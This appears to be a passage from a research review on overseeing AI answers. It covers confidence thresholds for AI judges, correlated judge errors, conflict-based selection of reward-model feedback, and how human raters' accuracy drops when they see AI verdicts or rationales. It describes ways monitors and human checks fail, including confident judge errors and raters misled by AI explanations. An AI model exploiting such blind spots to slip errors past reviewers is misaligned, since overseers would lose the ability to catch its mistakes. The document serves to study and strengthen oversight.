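Anyone who uses a confidence rule has to choose a threshold, and Li and colleagues recommend doing this with about 100 labelled cases of the kind the rule will handle. For each case, let d be 1 if the rule gets it right and the stronger judge gets it wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. They aimed to lose no more than two percentage points of accuracy. Choosing the lowest threshold whose average d was at least −0.02 missed this target in 40–50% of simulations. They therefore suggest requiring

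d̄ − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02,

where d̄ is the average of d, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of cases. With about 100 cases, this reduced the failure rate to about 5%.

When something misleads the judge, its confidence is a poor guide to whether its verdict is right. At confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, JEV was wrong on 26 of 151 pairs when the worse answer was more elaborately written, but on only 7 of 136 when the two answers were similar in style. On open-ended responses with no reference text, its confidence averaged 0.91 but was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

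A confidence rule also accepts errors that a second judge wouldn't have caught. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared human grades of texts such as essays and chatbot replies with grades from JEV and three inexpensive language models. On JEV's 12 most confident errors in each of seven sets of texts, the language models repeated the error in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of the human grades were debatable, since raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 cases that had several raters. But sending an expert the cases with low confidence or a conflict would have missed most of JEV's confident errors here.

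### Conflicts between a model and its reward model

Developers can also use conflicts to decide which training examples people should label. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, tested this with a language model and a reward model, which scores the language model's answers during training. For each prompt x, the language model wrote eight answers. The researchers gave each answer y the conflict score

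|(r(x, y) − μᵣ)/σᵣ − (log π(y | x) − μ_π)/σ_π|,

where r is the reward and π(y | x) is the probability that the language model writes the answer. Each μ and σ is the average and standard deviation of the corresponding quantity over the eight answers. The score is high if the reward model likes an answer much more or much less than the language model's probability would suggest.

The researchers selected prompts where the two models ranked the answers very differently and the average conflict score was high. They collected feedback on those answers, retrained the reward model with it, and used the new reward model to train the language model. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen answers. The table shows the average scores at the settings that worked best.

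| Goal | No extra feedback | Feedback on random answers | Feedback on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (lower is better) | 3.92 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | −2.32 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

This supports using conflicts to choose what to label, but larger reward models gave the feedback instead of people, and they also scored the results. Choosing by conflict still beat choosing at random when GPT-4o gave the feedback. Both trained models were small, and the language model's probability is only a rough measure of its view of its own answer.

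Liu and colleagues regard agreement as low-risk because they assume the language model is already strong. In their safety experiment, however, some kinds of harm were missing from both models' training data, so both could favour the same harmful answer. A method that selects only conflicts would never send that answer for review.

### What helps people who check AI answers

What a person sees when judging a case can make their verdict better or worse. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had paid online raters check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. An AI checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while a majority vote of raters got 80.6% right. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters got 71.3% right and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences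 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on these low-confidence cases. Search results with quotations from web pages helped most. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict, which they didn't see, was right, and didn't fall when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made no clear difference in either case.

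When the raters were shown quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that increase, because the unaided verdicts used for comparison came from an earlier round. In a later round, when the raters had more experience, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate. Experts may be more like these experienced raters than like beginners.

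Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar problem with 416 paid raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Some raters saw three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short rationale. When Sonnet was wrong, the raters' majority verdict was right 36.7% of the time without these answers and 20.6% with them. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because raters who saw the answers did better when Sonnet was right. People are consulted to correct the model's mistakes, and seeing its answers seems to have made them do so less often, although the study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect.

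Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. Choosing between the human and AI verdicts by confidence didn't help much either. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using whichever was more accurate overall.

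### An order for expert review

These results suggest showing the expert only the question and the answer, and recording the expert's own view before showing the model's self-assessment, the judge's verdict or anything else. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw AI advice reduced over-reliance. Shi and colleagues list this as an idea still to test on safety tasks. Nobody has tested it with experts settling conflicts between a model and its judge, so its usefulness here is an inference.

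It may also be too expensive for long answers such as proofs. In that case, it seems reasonable to show the expert the disputed step first, without revealing who objected to it or what the judge decided. This is also an inference.

The expert should see the specific fault that the judge or the model alleges and whatever is needed to check it, such as an input that makes a program crash or a quotation that contradicts a factual claim. The tests with online raters support showing quotations without a verdict, at least for people new to the task. Extending this to proofs and programs is an inference. The answer may still be wrong even if the alleged fault does not exist.

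It may help to hide from the expert what the critic thinks the evidence shows. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built a system in which one model quotes evidence for or against a claim, and another decides what each quotation shows without knowing which side it was meant to support. The system uses a quotation only if the two models agree. They chose this design because other researchers had found that a score in the prompt influences a model judge even when the judge is told to ignore the score. They didn't compare it with a version that reveals the first model's view, so the benefit of hiding that view is unproven for models as well as for experts.

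Whenever the system reached a verdict, that verdict replaced the single judge's. This made every judge more accurate, by 3 to 10 percentage points, but it also overturned 4 to 5% of the judge's correct verdicts. An expert who changes their mind after seeing new material may likewise be switching from a right verdict to a wrong one, so the first verdict is worth keeping on record.

The expert should see the producing model's reply last, if at all, since replies changed few verdicts in the experiments with model judges. The reply is most likely to be useful when the expert is about to uphold the objection and the reply contains something the expert can check. Saving it for such cases is again an inference. A reply that contains only argument may do harm. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw no explanation.

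An organisation can test this order on its own work by mixing in cases whose correct verdict it already knows and recording the expert's view after each step. If the expert changes more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right after seeing the reply, the organisation should stop showing it.
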